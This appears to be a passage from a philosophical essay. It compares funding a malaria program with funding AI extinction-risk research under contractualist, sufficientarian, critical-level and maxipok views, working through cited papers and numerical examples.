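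One could object that donors owe a justification to future people in general, whoever they turn out to be. Rethink Priorities answers that contractualism is supposed to explain why people care about morality, and that most people do not care about justifying themselves to the distant future. This answer is weak because the same reasoning would apply to a company that saves a little money by burying a poison that is sure to kill a thousand people in 200 years. No particular possible person faces more than a minuscule risk of being a victim, so nobody would have a serious complaint. A theory that cannot explain why the company acts wrongly is flawed. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, proposes instead that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and so have at least some rights now.

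Even if future people have the same kind of claims as anyone else, this may not help B much. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, suggests that even if coming into existence benefits a person, it benefits her less than escaping extreme poverty would. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, assumes that future people have such claims but finds them weak because donors today have so little reliable influence on the far future.

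In Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), Marina Moreno considers a rule that serves the strongest claim. She thinks it probably does not favor the far future, even if the worst life of all is still to come, once the small chance of helping the person who will live it weakens that person's claim.

Fates worse than death complicate this comparison. Rethink Priorities accepts that someone whose risk of 50 years of torture could fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 may have a stronger claim than someone whose risk of dying now could fall from 20 to 10 percent. For that claim to be stronger, the torture must be more than 1,000 times as bad as death. For B to match A by preventing such a fate, the torture would have to be 2,000 times as bad as death, even at the top of B's range. If a child who dies loses 60 good years, each year of torture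 would have to be about 2,400 times as bad as a good year is good.

Fischer and his co-author add that an AI would have to go wrong in a very specific way to torture people, and that contractualists may have grounds to ignore very small probabilities. They imagine someone telling a child with malaria that he chose to slightly reduce an already minute risk of future torture instead of helping the child. The justification sounds strained, but they do not say how small a probability has to be before donors may ignore it.

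### A patient who needs 10 million dollars

Comparing people's risks one by one can also count against malaria programs. Suppose the same $10 million could instead save one patient from certain death. Her claim is 500 times as strong as that of any child in option A. In Amy's case a factor of 50 was probably enough, so a strict ex ante contractualist should save the patient and let about 2,000 children die.

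Rethink Priorities says that contractualists can favor charities that help more people per dollar, because so many people are about equally badly off. That reasoning works for comparing two malaria programs, but not for comparing bed nets with expensive hospital medicine, because a 2-in-1,000 risk of death is far from certain death. The argument for choosing nets over AI safety therefore also supports choosing the hospital medicine over nets.

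One solution, which Scanlon adopts, is to assess claims ex post, by the harms that people end up suffering. A would prevent about 2,000 deaths that are otherwise almost certain, even though nobody can name the victims in advance. Scanlon also lets numbers break ties between equal claims, so A takes priority over helping the patient. If a rescuer who can save either one person or two others treats the choice as one against one, the second of the two can complain that her presence made no difference.

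B does not win in the same way, even though it saves still more lives on average. Curran explains why with the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay for a treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives on average, but the only possible outcomes are that all 100 million die or that nobody does. The complaint of each of these people therefore has only five ten-millionths of its full strength, while each patient's complaint is almost undiminished.

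Moreno illustrates the same point with a ship and a disease. A 1-in-1,000 reduction in the chance that a ship with 1,000 people sinks saves one life on average, and so does the same reduction in each of 1,000 sick people's separate risk of dying. The chance of saving anyone is 0.1 percent for the ship and 63 percent for the disease.

The next table compares four uses of $10 million, including an imaginary project that removes a 3 percent risk of extinction from AI entirely.

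| Use of the money | Largest fall in one person's risk of death | Probability of saving anyone | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating one patient | From certain to almost zero | Almost 1 | 1 |
| Option A | 2 in 1,000 | Almost 1 | 2,000 |
| Option B at the top of its range | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Removing all AI extinction risk | 3 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 240 million |

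Strict ex ante contractualism ranks the options by the second column, strict ex post contractualism by the third, with numbers to break ties, and expected utility by the last. Rethink Priorities notes that the ex post version also favors the present poor over existential-risk work. That is right for A and B, but the concession about AI does not carry over to the ex post version. Removing a 3 percent risk of extinction is 15 times better than A on the ex ante version, but on the ex post version it ranks below A and even below the single patient, which is very hard to believe.

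### Frick's vaccines and Curran's volcano

Johann Frick gave the best-known defense of the ex ante version in 2015. Heikkinen simplifies it to a choice between two vaccines for a million children who will all die without one. The first fails in 1 percent of children at random. The second always works against the disease but kills 10,000 children who carry a known gene, and doctors know who they are. Ten thousand children die either way, so the vaccines are equally good on the ex post version, but the first is better on the ex ante version because the second is certain to kill particular children.

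Frick treats the strongest claim as only one consideration among several, though, because letting it decide everything would require society to sacrifice any number of unidentified people to save one identified person. This is probably the best reply to the case of the $10 million patient, but it also weakens the case against B. In Heikkinen's own example, a donor named Sarah can give $1 million either to about a thousand extremely poor households or to AI research. To keep the verdict in favor of the households, Heikkinen has to stipulate that the research is not overwhelmingly better in expected value.

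In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran tests the ex post version with a case in which a government can either fund engineering work to protect a city of 10 million from a 0.05 percent risk of a deadly volcanic eruption or pay for one patient's treatment. The engineering work would save 5,000 lives on average, yet contractualism seems to require treating the patient. Curran agrees that this would be hard to accept and suggests judging whole programs. A government that prepares for many volcanoes, floods and earthquakes can expect to save somebody eventually, even if no single project is likely to.

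Curran says that this reply has limits. A program with a 70 percent chance of saving lives would still lose to a rescue that was certain to succeed, and a useless project could pass the test by joining a useful program. The reply also fails for AI risk, because a program would need an impractical number of projects before anyone could expect it to save a life. Extinction makes the problem worse because it can happen only once, so a program of any size is unlikely to save anyone unless humanity was likely to die out without it.

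Philosophers have proposed several repairs. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists could not accept the implications of the ex ante version and should adopt the ex post one. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes reducing the strength of a complaint according to objective risk rather than the chooser's ignorance. That could help B, because if AI developers were already on course for a disaster that B's research would prevent, everyone alive would have a very strong claim to that research, although the donor would have no way of knowing this.

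### Letting similar claims add up

Many philosophers who reject full aggregation still let claims add up when they are close enough in strength. They would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but would not let the one die to cure any number of headaches. Rethink Priorities thinks Scanlon's argument about ties leads to this view. If each extra person has to make some difference, then the claims of enough people who face paraplegia must outweigh the claim of one person who faces death.

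Curran uses a test from Alex Voorhoeve to decide which claims are close enough in strength to count against each other. A smaller claim counts against a larger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare a stranger the larger one. Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. Harry ought to cross, even though he would run a very small risk of being hit by a car. So very small risks of death do not count against large ones.

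Applied to the table, the test gives more sensible results than either strict version. Most people would probably say that Harry may refuse a 2-in-1,000 risk of death. If so, the children's claims count against the patient's, and A is the better choice because there are so many children. Harry may certainly refuse a 3 percent risk, so removing all AI risk is better than every other option. But he should accept a risk of one in a million, so the claims in favor of B no longer count.

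As with precautions, the result for B depends on how many gifts people assess together. A thousand gifts could remove a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, and Harry could perhaps refuse to bear a risk that large. The same research could then deserve support as a government program but not as a series of donations, which seems arbitrary.

Defenders of B might compare the harms first and consider their probabilities afterwards. Death from AI is as bad as death from malaria, so all 8 billion claims would count. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that saves many passengers time but creates a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of an island. If convenience can never count against death, however improbable, no airline could use the route.

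Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, object that people can have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war even though each person's contribution has only a tiny expected benefit for anyone else. Heikkinen answers that small claims lose only when they compete with a much stronger one. A citizen should vote, but not if it means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station. He still thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to accommodate them, because nearly all the projects they recommend offer either small benefits or small chances of benefit. Curran suspects that no moral theory can both protect people like Jones and allow for work on catastrophic risks.

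### Preventing catastrophes for people now alive

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, leave future generations out of their main argument. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and assume that this would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which amounts to 181,500 expected lives saved across 330 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, and with a discount of 7 percent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefit five times as large.

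The figure of 181,500 lives comes from aggregating a 0.055-point increase in each American's chance of surviving the decade. No American gains more than that. If the government could instead use the money to treat patients who would otherwise certainly die, each patient's claim would be about 1,800 times as strong as any other citizen's, and a strict contractualist would have to treat the patients even if there were far fewer than 181,500 of them.

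Without such competition, justifying the policy requires much less aggregation. An equal share of the cost is about $1,200 per American, and on the same assumptions each person's added safety is worth nearly $2,000. Every citizen could then accept the policy as a kind of insurance, except perhaps those too poor to spare $1,200.

A reduction of 0.5 points lowers each American's risk by about 0.28 points, more than A achieves for each child. Catastrophe prevention on this scale could therefore satisfy the concession in *If contractualism, then AMF*, but it would cost $400 billion. If the effect is proportional to the spending, $10 million lowers the risk by 1 in 8 million and saves about 625 lives worldwide in expectation, compared with 2,000 for A. On these figures, a donor who adds up everyone's claims should still choose A, unless she finds a project that does much better than the average.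 Shulman and Thornley expect the best measures on their list to be more cost-effective than the list as a whole.

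## Setting a threshold of adequate welfare, and what extinction does to it

A donor who wants to put the worst-off first may want everyone to have enough, without caring who has the very least or whose claim is strongest. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, connects it with the common belief that a state should provide its citizens with adequate healthcare, education and safety. Rawls's duty of assistance to poor societies has a similar cutoff.

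The view gives extreme poverty an obvious priority. It has more trouble with extinction, because nobody in an empty world has too little.

### What counts as enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt started the modern debate about sufficiency in 1987. He claimed that what matters is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough" (quoted in Knight's *Enough Is Too Much*). Frankfurt wrote mainly about money, and thought a person has enough when she is content with what she has, or could reasonably be. He mainly wanted to criticize egalitarians, as Benbaji's *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* points out, and he did not develop the idea into a full theory of distribution.

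Roger Crisp held that a person has too little if an impartial spectator would feel compassion for her. On his view, benefits to people below that threshold take absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Above the threshold, it makes no moral difference who gets a benefit. For example, if some fine wine could go to either the rich or the super-rich of Beverly Hills, nobody has a reason to favor the rich.

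Robert Huseby set the line at a level of welfare that gives a person a reasonable chance of being content, which is well above the point where life becomes worth living. Liam Shields did not give absolute priority to people below the line. On his view, reasons to help someone may weaken gradually as she becomes better off, and the line is where that pattern changes abruptly. This allows a large benefit above the line to outweigh a small one below it.

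These accounts mostly treat welfare as a single quantity. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) develops a version for several goods, in which a person has enough only if she has enough of each, so extra income cannot make up for a lack of medicine.

### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

When it is impossible to bring everyone up to the line, a sufficientarian needs a way to compare the remaining failures. Frankfurt's answer was to maximize the number of people who have enough. If the population is fixed, this is the same as minimizing the number who don't. The alternative is to add up how far people fall short. If θ is the line and *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s lifetime welfare, the total shortfall is

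Σ (θ − *w*ᵢ), summed over everyone with *w*ᵢ < θ.

Zameska, who defends a version of sufficientarianism for setting healthcare priorities, gives an example in which the threshold is 10. One society has two people at −10, and another has one person at −100 and one at −1,000. By headcount, the societies are equally good, because nobody in either has enough. The total shortfall is 40 in the first and 1,120 in the second.

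Counting the people above the threshold also favors those who are easy to lift over it. Richard Arneson imagined millions of people living in conditions like those of a concentration camp. A donor could raise all of them almost to the threshold, or give one person just below it the tiny benefit she needs to cross it. Only the second option would increase the number of people above the threshold.

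Zameska accepts this result, since Zameska's view first minimizes the number of people below the line and uses the total shortfall only to break ties. The defense relies on a case from Yitzhak Benbaji in which 100,000 young people are dying. One medicine would cure one of them, and another would give each of them one very pleasant day. Adding up small benefits can favor the pleasant days, which Zameska finds at least as hard to accept as Arneson's case. But a donor can reject the pleasant days without giving priority to the number of people below the line, by holding, as many critics of full aggregation do, that a day's pleasure is too small to count against a life.

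### How extinction removes everyone below the line

Suppose a donor measures lifetime welfare in good years, counting a year of destitution as less than one, and sets the threshold of adequate welfare at 50. The table compares four possible futures and includes only people born after a certain date.

| Later people | Number below the line | Total shortfall | Number with enough |
|---|---|---|---|
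| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 billion with 70 good years each | 0 | 0 | 10 billion |
| 10 billion with 70 each, except for one with 49 | 1 | 1 | 9,999,999,999 |
| 1 million with 20 each | 1 million | 30 million | 0 |

If the donor wants to minimize either the number of people below the line or their total shortfall, the empty future ranks above the third one, in which 10 billion people live well and one person misses the line by a single good year. A future in which everybody lives well only ties with the empty one. Poverty statistics often use the share of people below the line instead, but that share is undefined for an empty population, so it can't be used to compare the empty future with the others.

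Few people accept this ranking. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, calls the belief that extinction would be better than long survival "antinatalism" and thinks only a few theorists hold it. Most sufficientarians did not intend to endorse it.

As with negative utilitarianism, the verdict could change if other animals outlived humanity. *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* extends sufficientarianism beyond humans, and on such a view the shortfall after human extinction would not be zero. Whether human survival would make it larger or smaller depends on how people would treat animals. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on The Weight of Suffering* adds, in discussing a related view, that even the end of all sentient life might not be best if such life later evolved again in a worse form. The value of human survival would still depend on what happens to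 other animals.

### Ways to count extinction as a loss

The table left out the people whom extinction would kill, many of whom would die before reaching the threshold. Suppose 5 billion people now alive would each get 70 good years if humanity survived, but only 25 if it went extinct. We can leave out the other 3 billion to keep the arithmetic simple.

If humanity survives, the 80 billion future people in the running example are born. A tenth of them, a share close to today's rate of extreme poverty, get 25 good years each, and the rest get 70. In a third outcome, an AI catastrophe kills 99 percent of humanity and leaves the survivors destitute. The survivors get 30 good years each, and their billion descendants get 20. The figures in the next table are rounded.

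| Outcome | Number below the line | Total shortfall | Number with enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 8 billion | 200 billion | 77 billion |
| Destitute survivors | 6 billion | 155 billion | 0 |
| Extinction | 5 billion | 125 billion | 0 |

Counting the dead makes extinction a grave loss, but it still has the fewest people below the threshold and the smallest total shortfall. Minimizing insufficiency therefore ranks extinction first, the collapse second and ordinary survival last. This reverses the order in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, where Alexandrie and Eden discuss Derek Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, one that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They say that, insofar as human life is valuable, the first is clearly better than the second and the second better than the third.

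Survival would rank first if fewer than 5 billion of the 80 billion later people, about 6 percent, fell to 25 good years. But that limit falls the longer humanity lasts, to 0.6 percent with 800 billion later people. Counting the dead also gives no reason to object if a generation has no children, since nobody's life is cut short.

Frankfurt's own aim, to maximize the number who have enough, gives the opposite result, because 77 billion people have enough if humanity survives and none do if it goes extinct. But this aim gives no weight to people below the line, so the collapse ties with extinction even though it adds a billion destitute lives. In one of Zameska's examples, again with the line at 10, a society with one person at 11 and any number of people in terrible misery beats a society of three people at 9. A compromise could subtract some multiple of the number below the line from the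 number above it. In the table, survival would then beat extinction unless each person below the line counted for more than about 26 people above it. Sufficientarians who want absolute priority for people below the line cannot accept any such multiple.

The remaining option is to count only people who will exist whatever anyone does, which in practice means those now alive. Extinction then harms 5 billion people and has no compensating advantage. The collapse is slightly better than extinction, because the survivors get a few more good years. But this restriction also excludes the billion descendants, so the view loses one of its main attractions.

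In *Do Future People Matter?*, Bailey explains that attraction with Parfit's example of a government that can conserve resources or use them up. Using them up would slightly benefit people for two centuries and leave later generations much poorer. It would also change who is born, so the poor people of the future would not have existed if the government had conserved. If their lives are worth living, using up the resources has not made them worse off. A sufficientarian can still condemn that policy because it leaves more people below the threshold, but only by counting people whose existence depends on the policy.

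### Options A and B with a line at 50 good years

On the same figures, A, the malaria program, is expected to save 2,000 children. Each would otherwise die after about 10 good years and is assumed to get 70 if saved. B, the AI-risk work, is expected to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million, the midpoint of its range.

| Aim | Effect of A | Effect of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people below the line | 2,000 fewer | 1,500 more | A |
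| Smallest total shortfall | 80,000 less | 37,500 more | A |
| Most people with enough | 2,000 more | 38,500 more | B |
| Fewest people below the line, counting only those now alive | 2,000 fewer | 2,500 fewer | B |
| Smallest total shortfall, counting only those now alive | 80,000 less | 62,500 less | A |

In the first two rows, B is worse than doing nothing because it makes future poverty more likely. In the last two rows, the choice depends on whether the donor counts people or adds up shortfalls. A child who dies of malaria falls 40 good years short of the threshold, while the victims of extinction fall 25 short on average, so adding up shortfalls favors A.

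The assumption that the rescued children get 70 good years is generous. If poverty kept them at 40, A would lift nobody over the threshold, and the total shortfall would drop by only 60,000. B would do better on both of the last two rows. Under a strict headcount, a donor would have no reason to save these children, which is a strong objection to that measure.

A donor who counts everyone's shortfall would rate a project that prevented the collapse no higher than one that prevented extinction, as long as a tenth of later people remained poor. This donor's reason to protect humanity's survival depends on ending poverty. If survival meant that everyone had enough, lowering the risk of collapse by 1 in 2 million would reduce the expected shortfall by about 77,500, nearly as much as A does.

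### Critical-level sufficientarianism

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, combine absolute priority below the line with a form of utilitarianism above it. Their rule compares two populations in two steps. It first considers only people below the line and prefers the population with the higher value of

Σ [*g*(*w*ᵢ) − *c*].

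The function *g* rises with welfare, but ever more slowly below the line, so a given gain counts for more the worse off the person is. The constant *c* is at least as high as any value of *g* below the line, and everyone below it therefore counts as a loss. If the two populations tie, the rule compares people at or above the line, using

Σ [*g*(*w*ᵢ) − *g*(α)].

Here α is the critical level, the welfare at which adding a person makes a society neither better nor worse. If *g* equals welfare above the line and α is 60, a person with 70 good years adds 10, and a person with 55 subtracts 5 even though she has enough.

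The larger *c* is, the more the first step resembles a headcount. If *c* is enormous, it outweighs differences in welfare, and the first step depends almost entirely on the number of people below the line, much as Frankfurt wanted. Taking one good year from a person exactly at the line to help someone far below it then makes things worse, because two people are now below the line instead of one. Setting *c* as low as possible avoids this and makes the first step a sum of weighted shortfalls.

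Bossert and colleagues prove that α cannot be lower than the line. Suppose α were 40 and the line were 50. Adding a person at 45 to a group of badly-off people would then improve that group. Since people below the line take absolute priority, a society in which she had 45 would be better than one in which she had 70 and everyone else had the same welfare as before. That is absurd, because raising her from 45 to 70 would benefit her and harm nobody. Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical-level Sufficientarianism*, study a simpler version, in which gains and losses are measured from the line itself.

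If there are enough resources for everyone, the two-step rule maximizes a welfare total while guaranteeing a minimum. Bossert and colleagues connect this with the income floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. Their rule also gives a ranking when the minimum can't be guaranteed.

The rule can also avoid two unwelcome results in population ethics. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The sadistic conclusion is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The rule avoids both only if the line is exactly where life becomes worth living and the critical level is higher. With the line at 50, one person at −10 could count as a smaller loss than ten people at 40. Bailey reports that Huseby responded by treating any life not worth living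 as worse than any number of merely insufficient ones. Moving the line to zero would mean that most people in extreme poverty lose their priority, since their lives are worth living.

Bossert and colleagues define the rule only for populations of at least one person, so strictly it does not cover extinction. In their proofs, however, they treat the sum for a group with no members as zero. If this convention is extended to a world with no people, both steps give zero. Any world with even one person below the line has a negative total at the first step, so it ranks below the empty world however well everyone else lives. If everyone has enough, the two worlds tie at the first step, and the populated world ranks higher at the second if its people are, on balance, above the critical level. If 10 billion people each had 55 good years and the critical level were 60, the empty world would rank higher.

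The rule still fails if we leave out the empty population. Under one of its axioms, adding the same people to two populations cannot change their ranking. Everyone who has already lived belongs to every possible history, so the comparison is between ending a non-empty population and adding more generations to it. Under the rule, adding a generation in which even one person falls below the threshold always makes the history worse.

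The deaths that extinction causes count too, but with the figures above they are not enough to make extinction the worse outcome. Extinction leaves 5 billion people with 25 good years and survival leaves 8 billion with 25, so extinction ranks higher at the first step, and the welfare of the 72 billion later people who have enough is never compared. A donor who applies the rule to expected values would choose A.

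### Thresholds between populations of different sizes

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga use the word "threshold" differently in a later paper, *Population ethics with thresholds* (2025). There it means the margin by which one population must beat another of a different size to count as better. They require this margin because people in one population may have no counterparts in the other, which makes comparisons difficult. They do not draw a line of adequate welfare or give priority to the badly off.

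For a population of *n* people with welfare *u*ᵢ and another of *m* people with welfare *v*ᵢ, the first is at least as good if

Σ (*u*ᵢ − α) − Σ (*v*ᵢ − α) ≥ *h*(|*n* − *m*|),

where α is again a critical level and *h* is the margin for that difference in size. (Some versions require the left side to be strictly greater.) When the sizes are equal the margin is zero, and the rule simply compares total welfare. If neither population beats the other by the margin, neither is better and they are not equally good either.

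With α at 50, survival in the earlier example produces 1,465 billion more good years than extinction, including 225 billion for people now alive. If the margin is 10 for each of the 80 billion additional people, the total margin is 800 billion, so survival is better. At 20 per person, the total is 1,600 billion, which is more than the difference between the outcomes, so they cannot be ranked. With either margin, the existence of a few poor people does not make extinction better than a world in which nearly everyone lives well.

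After the collapse, a billion destitute descendants each fall 30 good years short of the critical level, so extinction is better than the collapse with either margin. If the critical level were zero and the margin 10, the collapse would be better than extinction, because lives of 20 good years would count as gains. The choice of α therefore matters far more than the size of the margin.

The theory ranks outcomes, not gambles. If a donor multiplied the surplus from survival by B's 1 in 2 million chance, B would be worth about 730,000 good years, compared with 120,000 for A. She could not use this calculation with the wider margin, because survival would no longer count as better than extinction.

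### Whether absolute priority is excessive

Knight objects that sufficientarians demand too much for people just below the line. With the line at 100, they would rather have two people at 100 than one at 200 and the other at 99. They would prefer everyone to be at 100 even if billions of people could be at 200 while one was at 99. The same absolute priority for people below the line implies that extinction is better than a flourishing world with one person slightly below it.

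Knight also thinks that absolute priority is unfair. Suppose the threshold is 100, hardworking people deserve 200, and others, who burned down their own houses, deserve 90. A sufficientarian would give the hardworking 100 and the others 200 if the only alternative was to give the hardworking 200 and the others 99. Adding a concern for equality above the threshold doesn't help. Sufficientarians would still choose a society with people at 300, 100 and 100 over one with people at 200, 200 and 99, because lifting the third person to the threshold takes priority over equality.

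Crisp replied that only nontrivial benefits have absolute priority, and that the step from 99 to 100 may be trivial. Knight answers that, at some point, a tiny increase must then turn a benefit with almost no weight into one that outweighs any gain above the line. This answer is persuasive, and it applies equally to setting a minimum size for the shortfall.

Knight's alternative is weighted sufficientarianism, in which benefits below the line count for more than benefits above it, but not infinitely more. The weight still has to be reasonable, because a very high one gives the same verdict as absolute priority. Suppose the line is at 100 and a unit below it counts 101 times as much as a unit above it. Two people at 100 are then worth 20,200, and a pair at 200 and 99 is worth 20,199, so the two at 100 are still preferred. Any weight under 100 reverses this. Unlike absolute priority, this view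 requires the donor to defend a particular weight as well as a particular line.

Weighting can also solve the problem of extinction if the donor applies it to the good years people have rather than the ones they lack. Suppose each of a person's first 50 good years counts ten times as much as any later one. If the donor counts only people now alive, A is worth 840,000 weighted years and B 675,000, but B is worth more than 20 million once the 80 billion future people are included. However, this weighting brings back the repugnant conclusion. Poor lives add value as long as they are worth living, so enough lives of one good year each could outweigh any number of excellent ones.

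### Whether anything justifies the line

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) emphasizes that a donor can apply these rules only after choosing a threshold. Zameska replies to complaints that the threshold is vague by arguing that other theories have vague boundaries too. Segall raises a deeper objection in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, arguing that even a precise threshold would need some value to justify it, and he cannot find one.

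The value behind the threshold does not seem to be the good of the person helped. A spoonful of caviar might give a hungry homeless person and a wealthy connoisseur exactly the same pleasure, yet sufficientarians would give it to the homeless person. Segall strengthens the point with a patient, Bob, whose threshold is 20. Bob has an even chance of being at 19 or 21, and his doctors must choose a treatment before they know which. One treatment works only if he is at 19 and raises him to 21, so he ends up at 21 for certain. The other works only if he is at 21 and raises him to 30, so he has an even chance of ending up at 19 or 30. The second treatment gives him 24.5 on average and is plausibly better for him, but a sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to people below the threshold must choose the first.

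One reply is that sufficiency applies only to conflicts between people. Segall answers that if the threshold has a value beyond anyone's own good, it is puzzling that this value disappears when only one person is involved. Another reply is that sufficientarians should use sufficiency to judge final outcomes and a different rule for risky choices. Segall sees no good reason for this split, since someone who cares about lifting people over the threshold should also care about their chances of crossing it.

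Segall grants that egalitarians and advocates of priority for the worse-off face similar cases. But they can appeal to equality, or to the greater urgency of helping people the worse off they are, while virtue, desert, autonomy and fairness all fail to explain why one particular threshold should matter. A sufficientarian could answer that having enough is itself a basic value, as equality is for egalitarians, since Segall doesn't ask egalitarians to derive equality from something deeper. But this appeal is less convincing for sufficiency, because equality is a definite relation between people, whereas a threshold of 50 good years could almost as easily be 49.

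Segall's argument applies only to sufficientarians who rank outcomes as better or worse, not to those who think people owe it to one another to make sure that everyone has enough. Such a duty gives nobody a reason to empty the world by preventing people from existing, and killing them would clearly violate it. For the donor, this duty supports A directly and B as protection for people now alive. It does not by itself give her a reason to want the 80 billion future people to be born.

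## Treating civilization's survival as the threshold: maxipok

A donor can also set a threshold for humanity as a whole and consider only whether civilization survives with its potential intact. Bostrom proposed such a rule, maxipok, in *Existential Risks* as an alternative to maximin. A donor following maxipok maximizes the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

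### What counts as good enough

Bostrom thought the combined risk of existential catastrophe was substantial, and that putting it below 25 percent would be misguided. He argued that because the loss would be enormous, reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He also worried that donors spread their efforts over "feel-good projects". Working on existential risks may be less satisfying than other charity because they do not make anyone suffer now, but "feel-good" is a poor description of a program that saves 2,000 children.

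Bostrom presented maxipok as a rule of thumb "at best", since people clearly have moral aims besides preventing global disaster. A year later, *Astronomical Waste* went further, arguing that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four".

If "OK" stands for all the outcomes without an existential catastrophe, the rule picks the act *a* that achieves

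maxₐ *P*(OK | *a*).

Bostrom called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", because every outcome above the threshold is good enough and the rule does not rank one above another. Unlike outcome maximin, however, maxipok responds to probabilities. It always favors a higher chance of an OK outcome, and raising that chance from 98 to 99 percent counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 51. A person who follows maxipok therefore chooses exactly like someone who maximizes expected utility and gives every OK outcome a value of 1 and every catastrophe a value of 0.

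Maxipok can conflict with a threshold set for individuals. Suppose in one future everyone has enough, but technology never advances again. In another, civilization flourishes for millions of years while a tenth of its people remain destitute. Bostrom counts permanent technological arrest as an existential disaster, so under maxipok the first future is a disaster and the second is OK. A donor who wants nobody to fall below an adequate standard of living would prefer the first.

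### Options A and B under maxipok

Maxipok favors option B, the AI-risk work, over option A, the malaria program, if B lowers the probability of existential catastrophe more than A does, however small the difference. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that $100 spent on biosecurity adds 200 million expected lives if the future holds 10²⁴ people. This implies that $10 million lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 50 billion. If B did no better than that, it would save less than a fifth of an expected life among people now alive, and maxipok would still rank it above saving 2,000 children, unless saving them lowered the risk more.

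Bostrom's best defense is that the future may be so large that maxipok and expected utility lead to the same choice. With 10²⁴ future people, reducing existential risk by even 1 in 50 billion is worth 20 trillion lives. With the 80 billion future people in the running example, the same reduction is worth about two lives, and A has much higher expected utility. Maxipok is therefore a useful shortcut only for donors who count future people and expect an immense number of them.

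If neither option changes the risk, maxipok ranks them equally. The donor must then justify saving the children by appealing to one of the other moral aims Bostrom mentions.

### Whether relieving poverty helps humanity survive

Poverty relief might itself make existential catastrophe less likely. Healthier and better educated people could do more to solve global problems, and less desperate countries might cooperate more easily. Bostrom recommended peace, international cooperation and support for democratic traditions because they help in almost every scenario. He also pointed out that measures against ordinary epidemics protect people from the worst pandemics, so a malaria program that improved disease monitoring could help a little. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) accepts that Bostrom's argument shows humanity's long-term potential matters a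 great deal, but argues that it does not single out work on existential risk, because many kinds of action may affect that potential.

Still, A's effect on the risk is probably very small. The 2,000 children it saves are 1 in 4 million of the world's population. If they reduced existential risk by the same proportion, a total risk of 5 percent would fall by 1 in 80 million. B, at the midpoint of its range, lowers the risk of extinction by 40 times as much. This estimate probably overstates A's effect, because children under five will not be old enough to work in science or government until the 2040s, and the most important decisions about AI may have been made by then.

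A could also raise the risk. Bostrom thinks the greatest dangers come from advanced technology, and economic growth could bring dangerous technology sooner. But he also thinks humanity needs technology to avoid existential disaster, since permanent stagnation would itself be such a disaster. Nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger. If saving the children raised the risk by one in a trillion, a strict follower of maxipok would rather waste the money than fund A. That is a good reason to treat maxipok as only a rule of thumb, as Bostrom does.

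The benefits of both options may also fade. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the measurable effects of global health and development work shrink to nothing within years or decades, and that the benefits of lowering near-term extinction risk will probably fade quickly too. If so, neither A nor B does much for the distant future, and the donor must again compare the people each would save now.

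Ending extreme poverty for all 800 million people living in it might affect existential risk much more than a single gift would. Even then, under maxipok, ending poverty would matter only as a means to survival. A government that followed the rule strictly would abandon the effort as soon as it found a cheaper way to reduce the risk by the same amount.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

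*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, objects that maxipok overlooks improvements to the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe. Let *P*ₓ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes act *x*, and let *K*ₓ be the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the same quantities if the person wastes the money instead. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the act adds *P*ₓ*K*ₓ − *P*₀*K*₀, which is equal to

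(*P*ₓ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*₀).

The first term, the act's existential impact, comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The second, its trajectory impact, comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok ranks acts by existential impact alone.

The paper illustrates the difference with a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government is worth 100, the calculation is as follows.

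| | Without the world government | With the world government |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding extinction | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 100 | 95 |
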